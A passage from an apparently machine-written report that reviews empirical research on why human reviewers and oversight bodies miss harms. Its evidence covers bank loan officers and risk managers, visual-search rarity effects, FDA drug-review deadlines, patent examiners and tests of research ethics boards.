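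Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers earned their main fee. Some got a fixed sum, some a share of the client's success, and some only the hope of future business. The type of fee made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even the advisers on a fixed fee were biased towards their clients. But the experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions and could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that pay is harmless.

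The third experiment paid all advisers a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, while others chatted with them for a few minutes first. The gap between the two sides' private valuations was again large ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and chatting with the client did not widen it significantly. The advisers suspected they were biased but underestimated by how much. Sellers' advisers thought their role had added about $1.1 million to their valuations, but those valuations averaged about $2.5 million above the experts' figure. Of all the advisers, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

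This bias affects how an organisation can use partisans. In the advocates model, it doesn't matter if each side comes to believe its own case, because a third person decides. But the bias is a serious problem when someone helps a project team prepare its safety case and then sits on the panel that judges it. Asking her to be impartial, or paying her to be accurate, may not remove the bias she acquired while preparing the case. The same bias could presumably affect a reviewer whose job is to find fault.

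### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate has to persuade people who know she was told to disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the experimenters had assigned a member to argue against the majority. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions.

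Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) reached a similar result in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Members who really preferred different options reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

One plausible explanation is that people discount an objection when they know the speaker had to make it. A devil's advocate may also give up sooner, since nobody expects her to win. Neither experiment counted the harmful proposals that groups approved, however, so it is an inference that better discussion leads to fewer missed harms. The results compare a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, so she may still be useful to a review body that has no sincere dissenter. An organisation can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it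 can appoint people who already have doubts about a type of project, which *Partisan Advocates* recommends on grounds of cost.

### Missing what is rare

Even a reviewer with no stake in the outcome may miss a harm because she has stopped expecting one. Most of the evidence for this comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

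People also miss rare targets more often outside the laboratory. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a report on work by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images came up in their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets, using millions of searches from a screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

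Searchers miss rare targets mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a consistent finding in the field that this threshold rises when targets are rare, while the ability to tell targets from other objects changes little. They also describe a second threshold, for how long a person searches before giving up. Eye-movement studies suggest that this one matters too. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare.

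Some of this caution is reasonable. In the bell curves used earlier, harmless cases are centred on 0 and harmful ones on 2. If half of the cases are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is 1, and the reviewer misses 16% of the harmful cases. If only 1% are harmful, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and she misses 90% of them. But if only 1% are harmful and missing one is 99 times as bad as rejecting a harmless case, the best threshold is 1 again. A reviewer who adjusts for how rare harm is, but not for how bad it would be, will therefore miss far too many harmful cases.

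Feedback seems to drive much of the adjustment. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying blast cells in which people became more reluctant to report a rare target only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. A review body for rare disasters gets similar feedback, since nearly every launch it approves goes well. If the finding carries over, a long run of good launches will make its members more reluctant to call anything dangerous, even if nobody pressures them.

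When people sort items one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rare, they can drift the other way and begin to count borderline items as belonging to it. A safety panel that never learns how its decisions turned out might likewise start to treat small flaws as serious. But this shift happens mainly in sorting tasks. In most of the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, removing feedback only stopped people from becoming more reluctant to report a target.

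*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the remedies Wolfe's group tried in seven experiments, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one helped. The experimenters inserted short bursts with common targets and feedback, then returned people to long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, so the method worked at least partly by lowering their threshold for reporting a target.

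Test submissions to a review body work on a similar principle, because they make flawed proposals less rare, but they may not be the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images to a breast-screening task did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, questioned whether people who miss rare targets really fail to see them. People who see mostly images without a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and sometimes they press "no" before they can stop themselves. When the experimenters let them correct their last answer, many of the misses disappeared. Later researchers still found that people missed rare targets in other tasks, so haste is probably only part of the explanation. Haste also matters least to a committee,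 which rarely approves a launch by reflex. But a committee can approve the thirtieth routine file in an afternoon with very little thought, and giving it a chance to reopen the decision the next morning would take little effort.

### Motive, attention and the distance from a safety committee

Motive mainly explains the results for volume pay and for the Gujarat auditors, because the same people did the job differently when their rewards changed. Attention and expectation mainly explain the effect of rarity, since it appears in volunteers who gain nothing from a miss. Neither explanation fits Moore and colleagues' advisers well. They wanted to be accurate and presumably paid attention, but they had already looked at the evidence from one side.

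*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared how reward and rarity affect detection. People detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, but rarity still had the stronger influence. Better incentives may therefore help reviewers catch some of the harms they miss through inattention, but probably not all.

None of these experiments closely resembles a committee facing a rare and severe harm. The loan officers' task was the most similar, since they read a file and decided whether to approve it. But they decided alone, one or two files in every six were bad, and the largest penalty for a mistake was 100 rupees, less than an hour's pay. If quality pay had exactly the effect shown in the table and only 10 proposals in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would catch about 3.9 of the harmful ones instead of 2.8. They would also block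 about 30 more harmless ones, or roughly 27 for each extra harmful one caught. That would be worthwhile if the harm were a disaster, but the reviewers would still miss about six of the ten harmful proposals.

The visual search experiments use realistic rates of rare targets, but the task is unlike a safety panel's work. Participants spend seconds on an image looking for something they could recognise, while a panel may spend days on a document and argue about a danger that nobody has seen before. Discussion might correct one member's lapse or spread one member's confidence to the rest, and experiments on people who search alone can't show which is more likely.

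Like panel members, the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment had to estimate an uncertain quantity, but most were strangers playing a role for an hour. A reviewer who has worked beside a project team for years has closer ties to it and also a professional reputation to protect.

The stakes and the auditors' careers were real in Gujarat. But violations there were common, and an engineer could check an auditor's figure by visiting the plant with the same instruments. Nobody can check an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand risk that way, so a company that wanted to pay its safety reviewers for accuracy would first have to find something else to measure.

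## Natural experiments in lending, drug approval and patents

Even in lending, where missed harms are relatively easy to count, fair comparisons are hard to find. At the European bank that Berg studied, 3.18% of the mortgages that risk managers approved defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of those that loan officers granted alone. The bank sent risk managers only the riskier applications, so the managers may still have prevented many defaults.

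### How a rule can stand in for an experiment

Suppose a bank scores applications from 0 to 100 and sends those below 50 to a second reviewer. An applicant with 49 points is probably much like one with 51, but only the applicant with 49 gets a second review. If the default rate drops abruptly just below 50, the second review is the likely reason. Economists call comparing cases just above and below a cutoff regression discontinuity. The method fails if somebody can adjust scores to move applicants across the cutoff, or if the bank also changes something else at 50, such as the interest rate.

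A change in the rule allows another comparison, called difference in differences. The bank might raise the cutoff from 50 to 60, so applications scoring between 50 and 59 also get a second review. A researcher then compares the change in defaults in that group with the change among applications the new rule doesn't affect. A better economy should help both groups, so any extra improvement in the first probably comes from the rule. The method assumes that defaults in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. Nobody can check that directly, but similar trends before the change make it more plausible.

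### Risk managers at a European bank

Berg used both methods on 76,372 mortgage applications from February 2008 to September 2011. The bank's system rated each application, with 1 the best, and compared the size of the loan with the property's value. At first, only loans larger than the property's value needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank extended the requirement to loans of 90% to 100% of the property's value if the application was rated 6, 7 or 8, and to some smaller loans rated 8.

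The table shows the share of loans in the 90% to 100% group that defaulted within two years.

| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 | Who had the final say from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5.3% | 3.4% | Loan officer |
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | Loan officer |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Risk manager |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Risk manager |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Risk manager |

Defaults fell at every rating, presumably in part because the economy was recovering, but they fell much further where risk managers had stepped in. If the default rate at rating 6 had fallen by the same proportion as the rate at rating 5, it would have ended at about 6.6%. It ended at 2.5%, roughly 60% lower. The full difference-in-differences estimate, which uses all the loans and adjusts for borrower and loan characteristics, is also a reduction of about 60% in the odds of default. Defaults in the two groups had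 followed similar trends in the five quarters before the change, and the extra drop came around May 2009 rather than gradually.

Comparing borrowers on either side of the cut-off gives a similar result. Before the change, borrowers with a rating of 6 defaulted more often than those with a rating of 5, as their worse rating would predict. Afterwards they defaulted less often. Berg estimates that a risk manager's involvement reduced the default rate at the cut-off by about 2.8 percentage points, from 4.4%. This comparison is less sharp than the example with 49 and 51 points, because the ratings are whole numbers and the estimate uses only two grades on either side of the cut-off.

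Loan officers might also have altered an application to avoid a risk manager. The bank's system stored the figures that officers first entered, so Berg could use the original rating instead of the final one. In the version of the analysis he used for this check, the estimated reduction in default rates fell from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points and became only marginally significant. The difference-in-differences result is therefore the firmer of the two. Berg's 2015 published article keeps the main finding that risk managers' involvement reduced default rates by more than 50%.

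### How much of the fall came from rejections

If the risk managers had rejected applications at random, the default rate among approved loans would not have changed. It fell by half, so either they picked out bad applications or their presence improved the applications in some other way.

If 5 in every 100 applications would default without a risk manager, halving the default rate leaves 2 defaults among the roughly 80 that the risk managers accepted. If rejections explained the whole reduction, the other 3 defaults would have been among the 20 rejected applications, a default rate of 15%. On these rough figures, the risk managers would have caught three of the five bad loans and rejected 17 good ones.

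Berg makes a similar calculation from the share of applications that ended in a loan. That share was 43% without a risk manager and 28% with one, about a third lower. If a third of the loans dropped out and the default rate halved, the missing loans would have defaulted at a rate of 10%. (Berg prints 15% here, but his formula gives 10%.) Out of every 100 loans, two thirds of the bad ones would then have disappeared, along with 30 good ones.

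Rejections alone can't explain why the share of applications ending in a loan fell by about a third, from 43% to 28%. If risk managers had turned down a fifth of applications that were otherwise like the rest, the share would have fallen only to about 34%. Some applicants may have gone elsewhere while they waited, or the riskier applicants may have been less likely to take up an offer anyway. Loan officers may also have dropped weak cases that they expected a risk manager to refuse.

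Berg leans towards deterrence as the explanation. In slides for a 2014 conference, he extends his comparison with the devil's advocate, observing that the Church rarely turned down a candidate, because the advocate's presence was enough to make everyone else behave. But he did not measure how much of the effect came from deterrence, and a rejection rate of one in five is not low.

Some of the improvement may have come from better information. In one of Berg's examples, a young couple with fixed-term contracts and no savings to contribute wanted to borrow €500,000. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw top grades from well-known universities and internships at respected firms, and approved the loan. In another, the loan officer had entered the same rental income twice. The risk manager rejected the application because the applicant could not safely afford the mortgage without the extra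 income.

Berg thinks the rejections were worth the lost business, because a default rate of 10% over two years is about 5% a year, and the bank earned a margin of only about 1% a year on its loans. But the bank expected to recover about 69% of the money when a loan of this kind defaulted, so a 5% default rate would cost it around 1.5% a year. The rejected loans would still have lost money on average, but much less than if the bank had recovered nothing. Many of the 30 good applicants that the bank lost for every 100 were probably profitable customers.

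### What the risk managers' success does and doesn't explain

Berg attributes the result to the opposed incentives of loan officers and risk managers. He tested two other explanations and found no sign of either. If risk managers helped because they had more experience, they should have helped most where the loan officer had little. If loan officers were going easy on long-standing customers, the effect should have been larger for those customers. But these tests are imprecise, and the one for experience could have missed even a twofold difference.

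The study also could not separate the effect of the risk manager's incentives from the other effects of adding a risk manager. Each reviewed application got a second reader, who had a veto, a fixed salary and a reputation that suffered from defaults. A second loan officer on a sales bonus might also have noticed that the rent appeared twice. The bank did not send any applications to a second reviewer whose pay depended on volume, which would have been needed to isolate the effect of the incentive. The study is therefore strong evidence for adding this kind of reviewer, but weaker evidence that the particular mandate matters.

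In *Session on "Risk Management"*, his comments on the paper at the same conference, the economist DeYoung called it high-quality work but wanted more from it. He asked why the bank didn't simply change how it paid its loan officers. He answered that retail lending depends on selling, so it can be efficient to let some people sell as hard as they can and pay others to weed out the mistakes.

DeYoung's objection about timing is harder to answer. The bank extended the review in 2009, during a downturn with very high mortgage defaults, and not during the preceding boom, when the extra review might not have paid for itself. Berg's comparison group accounts for a general recovery, but it can't show what risk managers would achieve in a good year, when fewer loans are bad and each rejection is more likely to be a mistake. DeYoung also wanted to know what happened to the bank's earnings, growth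 and staff turnover. Without those figures, we can say that the reviewers reduced missed harms, but not whether the bank set the right threshold.

### A bank that began paying for volume

In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied small-business lending in the New England division of a large American bank, where loan officers had always earned a fixed salary. In January 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half of them to 80% of the old level and added a bonus, because it wanted them to find new customers. Half of the bonus formula rewarded the amount lent, a quarter the number of loans and a quarter the speed of decisions.

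The two groups existed because an old merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and it introduced the bonus on only one of them. The assignment wasn't random, but it was unrelated to how well the officers lent. The two groups' applications and decisions had looked alike in 2004. The study covers more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers over two years.

Officers on the bonus approved 59% of applications, compared with between 44% and 51% for officers on a fixed salary, although they did not bring in more applications or better ones. The number of loans rose by 31% and the average loan grew by 15%. Officers granted more than the customer had asked for in 17% of cases, up from 3% or 4%. The average wait for a decision, previously 40 days, fell by about three days.

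Within a year of borrowing, 5.2% of the bonus group's customers had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 4.2% of the others. That is an increase of 24%, or about 28% after adjusting for differences between officers, industries and months. If the loans that officers would have made anyway had defaulted at the same rate as before, about 8% of the additional loans must have defaulted. This figure probably overstates the risk of the additional loans, because officers also increased the size of many other loans, and larger loans default more often.

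The approved borrowers looked as sound on paper as before. Their credit scores were no worse, and a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the previous year's loans predicted no rise in defaults. A manager checking the files against the bank's written criteria would have found little to object to. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had stopped acting on what they learned from talking to applicants, at least when it was unfavourable. Credit scores came to count for nearly twice as much in approvals, while the officers' own risk ratings lost about two thirds of their influence.

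Paying loan officers by volume therefore lowered the standard for a loan. In the experiment with Indian loan officers, it reduced refusals of good and bad loans about equally. In New England, officers also seem to have discarded information that had helped them tell good loans from bad, and so became worse at detecting the bad ones.

Under the bank's safeguards, an officer lost the bonus if later checks found unsatisfactory work in more than 5% of approvals. Each loan also needed the agreement of a branch credit committee, where the officer sat with a branch manager whose career depended on the success of the loans. These safeguards didn't prevent the decline. A likely reason is that the manager relied on the officer for any information that wasn't in the file, which would leave most of the real authority with the officer.

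The risk-management division was further away and did better. It tracked the pilot monthly, saw more defaults than expected and, at the beginning of 2006, advised management to end the bonus. Management did so about a year after introducing it. This quick response was possible only because borrowers started missing payments within months.

### Re-entering data until a loan passes

An organisation that distrusts its reviewers' judgment can replace it with a numerical score. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined a European bank that used such a score to decide on consumer loans. The loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the system produced a rating from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected anything worse than the cut-off. Officers could not overrule the system, but they could change the details and request a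 new rating, and they earned a bonus based largely on the amount they lent.

In one application from May 2009, a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900 asked to borrow €4,000. The application received a rating of 12, one grade too low to pass. The loan officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. When the officer then raised the debts to €19,000, the application failed again. The officer changed the figure back to €10,000 and granted the loan.

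Across 242,011 applications, officers requested 442,255 ratings, or 1.8 per application. The repeats were concentrated just beyond the cut-off, though many were presumably honest corrections. Until the end of 2008 the worst acceptable rating was 14, and officers requested an average of 2.1 ratings for applications that started at 14 and 3.2 for those that started at 15. When the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved with it, which honest mistakes would not explain. Officers then requested an average of 1.9 ratings for applications that started at 11 and 2.8 for those that started at 12.

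Defaults also point to manipulation. Among loans that only just passed under the first cut-off, 7.1% of those with one or two ratings defaulted within a year, compared with 12.2% of those with more. Under the second cut-off, the figures were 7.8% and 10.1%. The difference was clear only for loans right at the cut-off. Loans were also more likely to default when officers had made the changes quickly, and when they had lowered the customer's recorded debts or living costs. Those figures are the easiest to improve because an officer can leave something out, whereas extra income needs a supporting document.

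The bank's risk managers checked documents on a random sample of loans, but the official records kept only the last rating. Only one risk-management system stored every rating attempt, and the risk managers had rarely used it. Tightening the cut-off had also made the problem worse in one respect, because the bank did not lower the sales targets of its officers, who had to find the same amount of business among fewer eligible customers.

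A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), found manipulation among officers across the bank. Those who were behind on sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. Berg and colleagues estimate that the sales incentives reduced the bank's return on equity, its profit as a percentage of the shareholders' money, by 1.5 percentage points.

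Numerical cut-offs still have some use. Even the manipulated loans had to come close to the cut-off, and officers made fewer attempts on applications far below it. But a cut-off is weak when the person who wants approval supplies the inputs and can see the score before submitting. Keeping every attempt and showing reviewers the first one would take little effort. The same weakness affects a mandate that uses a score to decide which cases reach a review body, because a proposer who can adjust the score can avoid review.

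### Candour before a handover

Reviewers also have to admit when an earlier judgment has gone wrong. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examines how loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina reported on the companies they had lent to. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and then rated its risk every month from 1 (lowest) to 5. A bad rating was useful to the bank but also suggested that the officer had managed the account badly.

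The bank recommended that no officer keep an account for more than three years, so as the third anniversary approached, an officer could expect a colleague to take over the file and review it. Because accounts started on different dates, the researchers could compare the same officer's reports on companies at different points in the three-year period. Other banks' ratings of the same companies let them separate a change in the officer's reporting from a change in the company.

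During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than those of the other banks and less useful for predicting defaults. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after adjusting for the other banks' ratings. This reversed in the third year, and by the end of it, with a handover imminent, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1.

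The improvement also appeared for accounts that the bank did not hand over in the end, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce it. Separate ratings that a computer calculated from financial statements and repayment records showed no such pattern.

Hertzberg and colleagues attribute the change to officers' career incentives. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported bad news within six months of taking over suffered no career damage. Once a handover was near, officers were therefore better off reporting a problem themselves than leaving it for a successor to find. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their reporting.

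These officers were monitoring decisions they had already made rather than judging new proposals. The closest parallel is a review body that has approved something and must later decide whether to reopen the case. Its members have a similar reason to play down warning signs, which a fresh reviewer lacks. However, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) point out in *Costs of Job Rotation* that rotation can also weaken effort, because a successor has less reason to work hard on an unfinished job if management can't verify who did what. Frequent rotation would probably do more harm in technical safety reviews than in lending, because those reviews often depend on knowledge that takes years to build up.

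### Risk committees and chief risk officers

Studies that compare whole banks provide weaker evidence about cause. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of how strong and independent each American bank's risk managers were. The index covers, for example, whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is a senior executive and how active the board's risk committee is. Banks with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days.

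Banks choose how powerful their risk managers are, so a cautious chief executive may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The officer would then get credit for the chief executive's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli control for size, profitability, executive pay and other differences, but they can't measure caution directly.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, provided a better test because it forced some banks to act. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these with similar banks that already had them. Risk, measured mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, fell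 in both groups after the law. It fell no more at the banks that had to create a committee than at the others.

However, only 14 banks had to add a committee, and only four had to appoint a chief risk officer. Those four became riskier relative to the rest, but four is too few to support a conclusion. Share prices also measure a committee's work only indirectly.

The two findings are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing risk managers had, whereas the law mostly required banks to have them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have created a committee or a post without giving it any power. They also note that banks used the word "risk" in their annual reports about 170 times on average in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, which may reflect closer attention to risk or only better presentation.

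*Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank Act* (Degl'Innocenti, Zhou and Zhou, 2023) studied 60 banking groups with more than $10 billion in assets and found that credit risk rose at complex banks after the law, compared with simpler ones. The complex banks had many non-bank subsidiaries or unusually risky business outside ordinary banking. Their bad loans increased by 0.48 percentage points, more than a third of the average level. Their risk managers' scores on Ellul and Yerramilli's index also fell relative to those at simpler banks.

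Bad loans rose at the same time as risk managers became weaker, but management could have caused both changes by deciding to chase higher returns. The law also changed many other things, and complex banks may have come out of the financial crisis with different problems from simple ones. Degl'Innocenti and colleagues matched similar banks and ran several checks, which makes the rise in bad loans more credible but doesn't show that weaker risk managers caused it. Berg's study is better evidence on that question because it follows individual loans to the person who approved them.

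### Deadlines and workload at outside gatekeepers

Some of the best evidence on time pressure comes from two US government agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Patent and Trademark Office. They review other organisations' proposals, and the applicants can't dismiss the reviewers or decide their promotions. An internal review body lacks that protection, so its results may differ. But its members also have deadlines and have to do something when time runs out.

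Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications by a set date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before these deadlines. They compared new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious warning label.

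Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so these estimates are very uncertain. For withdrawals, the plausible range ran from 1.3 times to almost 28 times. FDA economists and colleagues replied in a letter to the same journal that some of the data was wrong and that they found no significant link using the agency's own records. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and different colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size.

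Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they reach the deadline more often and also turn out worse. This is plausible when the comparison is with drugs the FDA approved early, but less convincing when it is with drugs approved after the deadline, since those took even longer to review.

FDA reviewers must make a decision by the deadline, but they can refuse the drug or request more evidence. Under this gatekeeping mandate, the company bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer who runs out of time should not approve the drug. If the deadline effect is real, the burden of proof did not fully protect the agency from hurried approvals. Reviewers who refuse a drug after months of work must defend that choice to the company and to patients, so approval may be easier.

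An American patent examiner, by contrast, has to grant an application unless she can show why it fails, for instance by finding an earlier invention that is too similar. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studies what happens when examiners have less time. They have about 19 hours per application on average, and each promotion reduces that time by roughly 10% to 15%, on the assumption that experienced examiners work faster.

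Frakes and Wasserman followed the same patent examiners through several promotions and found that the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents as their reviewing time shrank. The additional patents were of below-average quality. A promotion can also bring more independence from supervisors, which may explain part of the change. But the result is what one would expect from a pro-approval mandate, because examiners with less time have less chance to find a reason to refuse. An organisation that gives its review body such a mandate should expect cuts in reviewing time to increase approvals and lower their average quality.

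### When a yes brings in money

The patent office gets almost all its funding from fees. Applicants pay one fee to file, but they owe an issue fee and several later fees to keep the patent in force only if the office grants it. In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013), Frakes and Wasserman asked whether this fee structure affected the office's decisions after it came to depend on fees in the early 1990s.

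If money influenced the patent office's decisions, the office should have become more willing to grant patents where they brought in the most fees. The study found that grant rates rose for technologies whose owners usually keep paying to renew their patents, relative to other technologies. They also rose for large companies, which pay full fees, relative to small ones, which get a discount. A general change in the quality of inventions would not easily explain that pattern, although other developments in the same industries might account for some of it.

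Examiners receive none of this money, so the effect must have reached them indirectly, perhaps through guidance, training or the way managers judged their work. A fixed salary therefore seems to give reviewers only partial protection from financial pressure when their organisation needs the income. The fees that independent IRBs earn raise a similar concern. A company's internal review body usually collects no fees, but the company earns nothing from a product that the body blocks, and the sums involved are much larger than a patent renewal fee.

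## Research ethics boards: test submissions, records and surveys

An ethics board, unlike a bank, seldom learns which of its decisions were wrong. Some researchers have therefore tested boards by sending them proposals with known flaws, or by asking a second board to judge a proposal the first had reviewed.

### Proposals with built-in flaws

In a study published in 1982, Goldman and Katz sent the same three proposals to 32 boards at large American universities with medical schools, and 22 boards reviewed them. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, each proposal had serious ethical problems, a flawed research design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently, but they did not consistently find the same faults. Because the boards had agreed to take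 part, they presumably knew that their decisions would not affect any patients, which may have changed how carefully they read the proposals.

The chair of one of the boards replied that judging scientific design wasn't part of a board's job. This is a dispute about the mandate. A board that ignores design will approve a badly planned study as long as it looks safe. But a study that can't answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. Federal rules require the risks to be reasonable given the expected benefits, so it is hard to see how a board could ignore design entirely.

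Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) tested whether boards react to anything besides risk, using fictitious proposals that varied in political sensitivity and ethical flaws. According to Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, they found tentative evidence that boards refused politically sensitive studies more often than comparable studies on less sensitive topics. Ceci and colleagues argued that some boards were worried about the findings' possible political implications. If so, those boards exceeded their mandate, because under federal rules they should not consider a study's long-range effects on public policy.

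That experiment is now four decades old. Lemmon and Smith (2026), in *Perceived Risk and Review Decisions for Politically Sensitive Research Protocols*, planned a similar one in which review boards in Texas and volunteers would judge matched protocols that differ only in how sensitive the topic is. As of May 2026, Lemmon and Smith expected the sensitive versions to fare worse but had not announced results.

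### One protocol, two committees

American laboratories that experiment on animals usually need approval from a committee much like an ethics board, which weighs the animals' pain and stress against the value of the research. For *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) randomly sampled 50 of these committees and asked each for the last three animal-behaviour protocols it had reviewed. A second committee from the sample then reviewed each protocol and could approve it, approve it with conditions, ask for more information or reject it.

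Across the 150 protocols, the two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. Most of the protocols that one committee disapproved were approved by the other. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a 2001 summary in the journal Animal Welfare, reports that agreement was no better than chance even for the protocols with the most severe procedures. Committees can still agree often by chance. Two committees that each approve 90% of protocols at random will agree on 82% of them.

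The second committees tended to be harsher than the first, perhaps because they would never have to face the researcher, but Plous and Herzog found that this did not fully explain the result. The quality of the paperwork may have contributed, since the reviewers judged 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about why the study needed those animals. Plous and Herzog suggested better training for reviewers and a more standard process.

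The study was too small to show whether the committees could spot a dangerous protocol. Suppose 5% of protocols are harmful, and every committee rejects half of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. Two such committees would both reject about 3.3 of 150 protocols, compared with 2.2 if their decisions were unrelated. Nobody could detect a difference of about one protocol in a sample of this size. The study is better evidence about ordinary proposals, whose chance of approval seems to have depended heavily on which committee read them.

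The National Academies also describe a more direct approach that a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments took in the 1990s. The committee collected the documents for 125 studies on human subjects that federal agencies had approved and funded, about two thirds of them involving radiation. Two people read each set and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or a 5, and all of these carried more than minimal risk. Some consent forms, for example, suggested that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely.

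Studies like these would normally have passed an ethics board first, so the 14% is a rough estimate of how often boards approved studies that raised serious concerns. It counts concerns that reviewers recorded, not injuries.

### The fake device study

In the GAO operation of 2008 and 2009, the boards did not know that they were being tested. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress that his investigators had invented a medical device company, with a mailbox for an address, and asked three independent boards to approve a trial of its product on women recovering from surgery. The hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2009), adds that the trial involved pouring a litre of the product into each patient's abdomen, and that the protocol named only the active ingredient, which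 made up 2.5% of the mixture. GAO had modelled the study on a real one, for a product that the FDA took off the market after deaths and infections.

Two of the boards refused to approve the proposal. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and its manager worried that the product could cause sepsis. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and a member later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators lacked the expertise to answer the boards' questions and withdrew the proposal.

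The third board, Coast IRB in Colorado Springs, approved the study 7–0. It had asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could follow, but not for the animal results. GAO had falsely told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and Coast did not check the FDA's public database. A doctor on the board wondered whether the claim was true, but wrote that it would not affect his recommendation. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted without reading the full protocol, so the seven votes may have given little more protection than a single vote would have.

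Five months later, the congressional committee asked Coast for its documents on the study, and Coast's staff discovered the deception in four or five hours. The board could have found the problem, but nothing in its routine prompted anyone to look.

None of the three boards questioned the investigators' forged medical licence or invented CV. Two still refused because the file contained too little evidence that the product was safe. Their gatekeeping mandate protected patients even though the reviewers believed a false story, because the applicant had to produce evidence of safety and couldn't.

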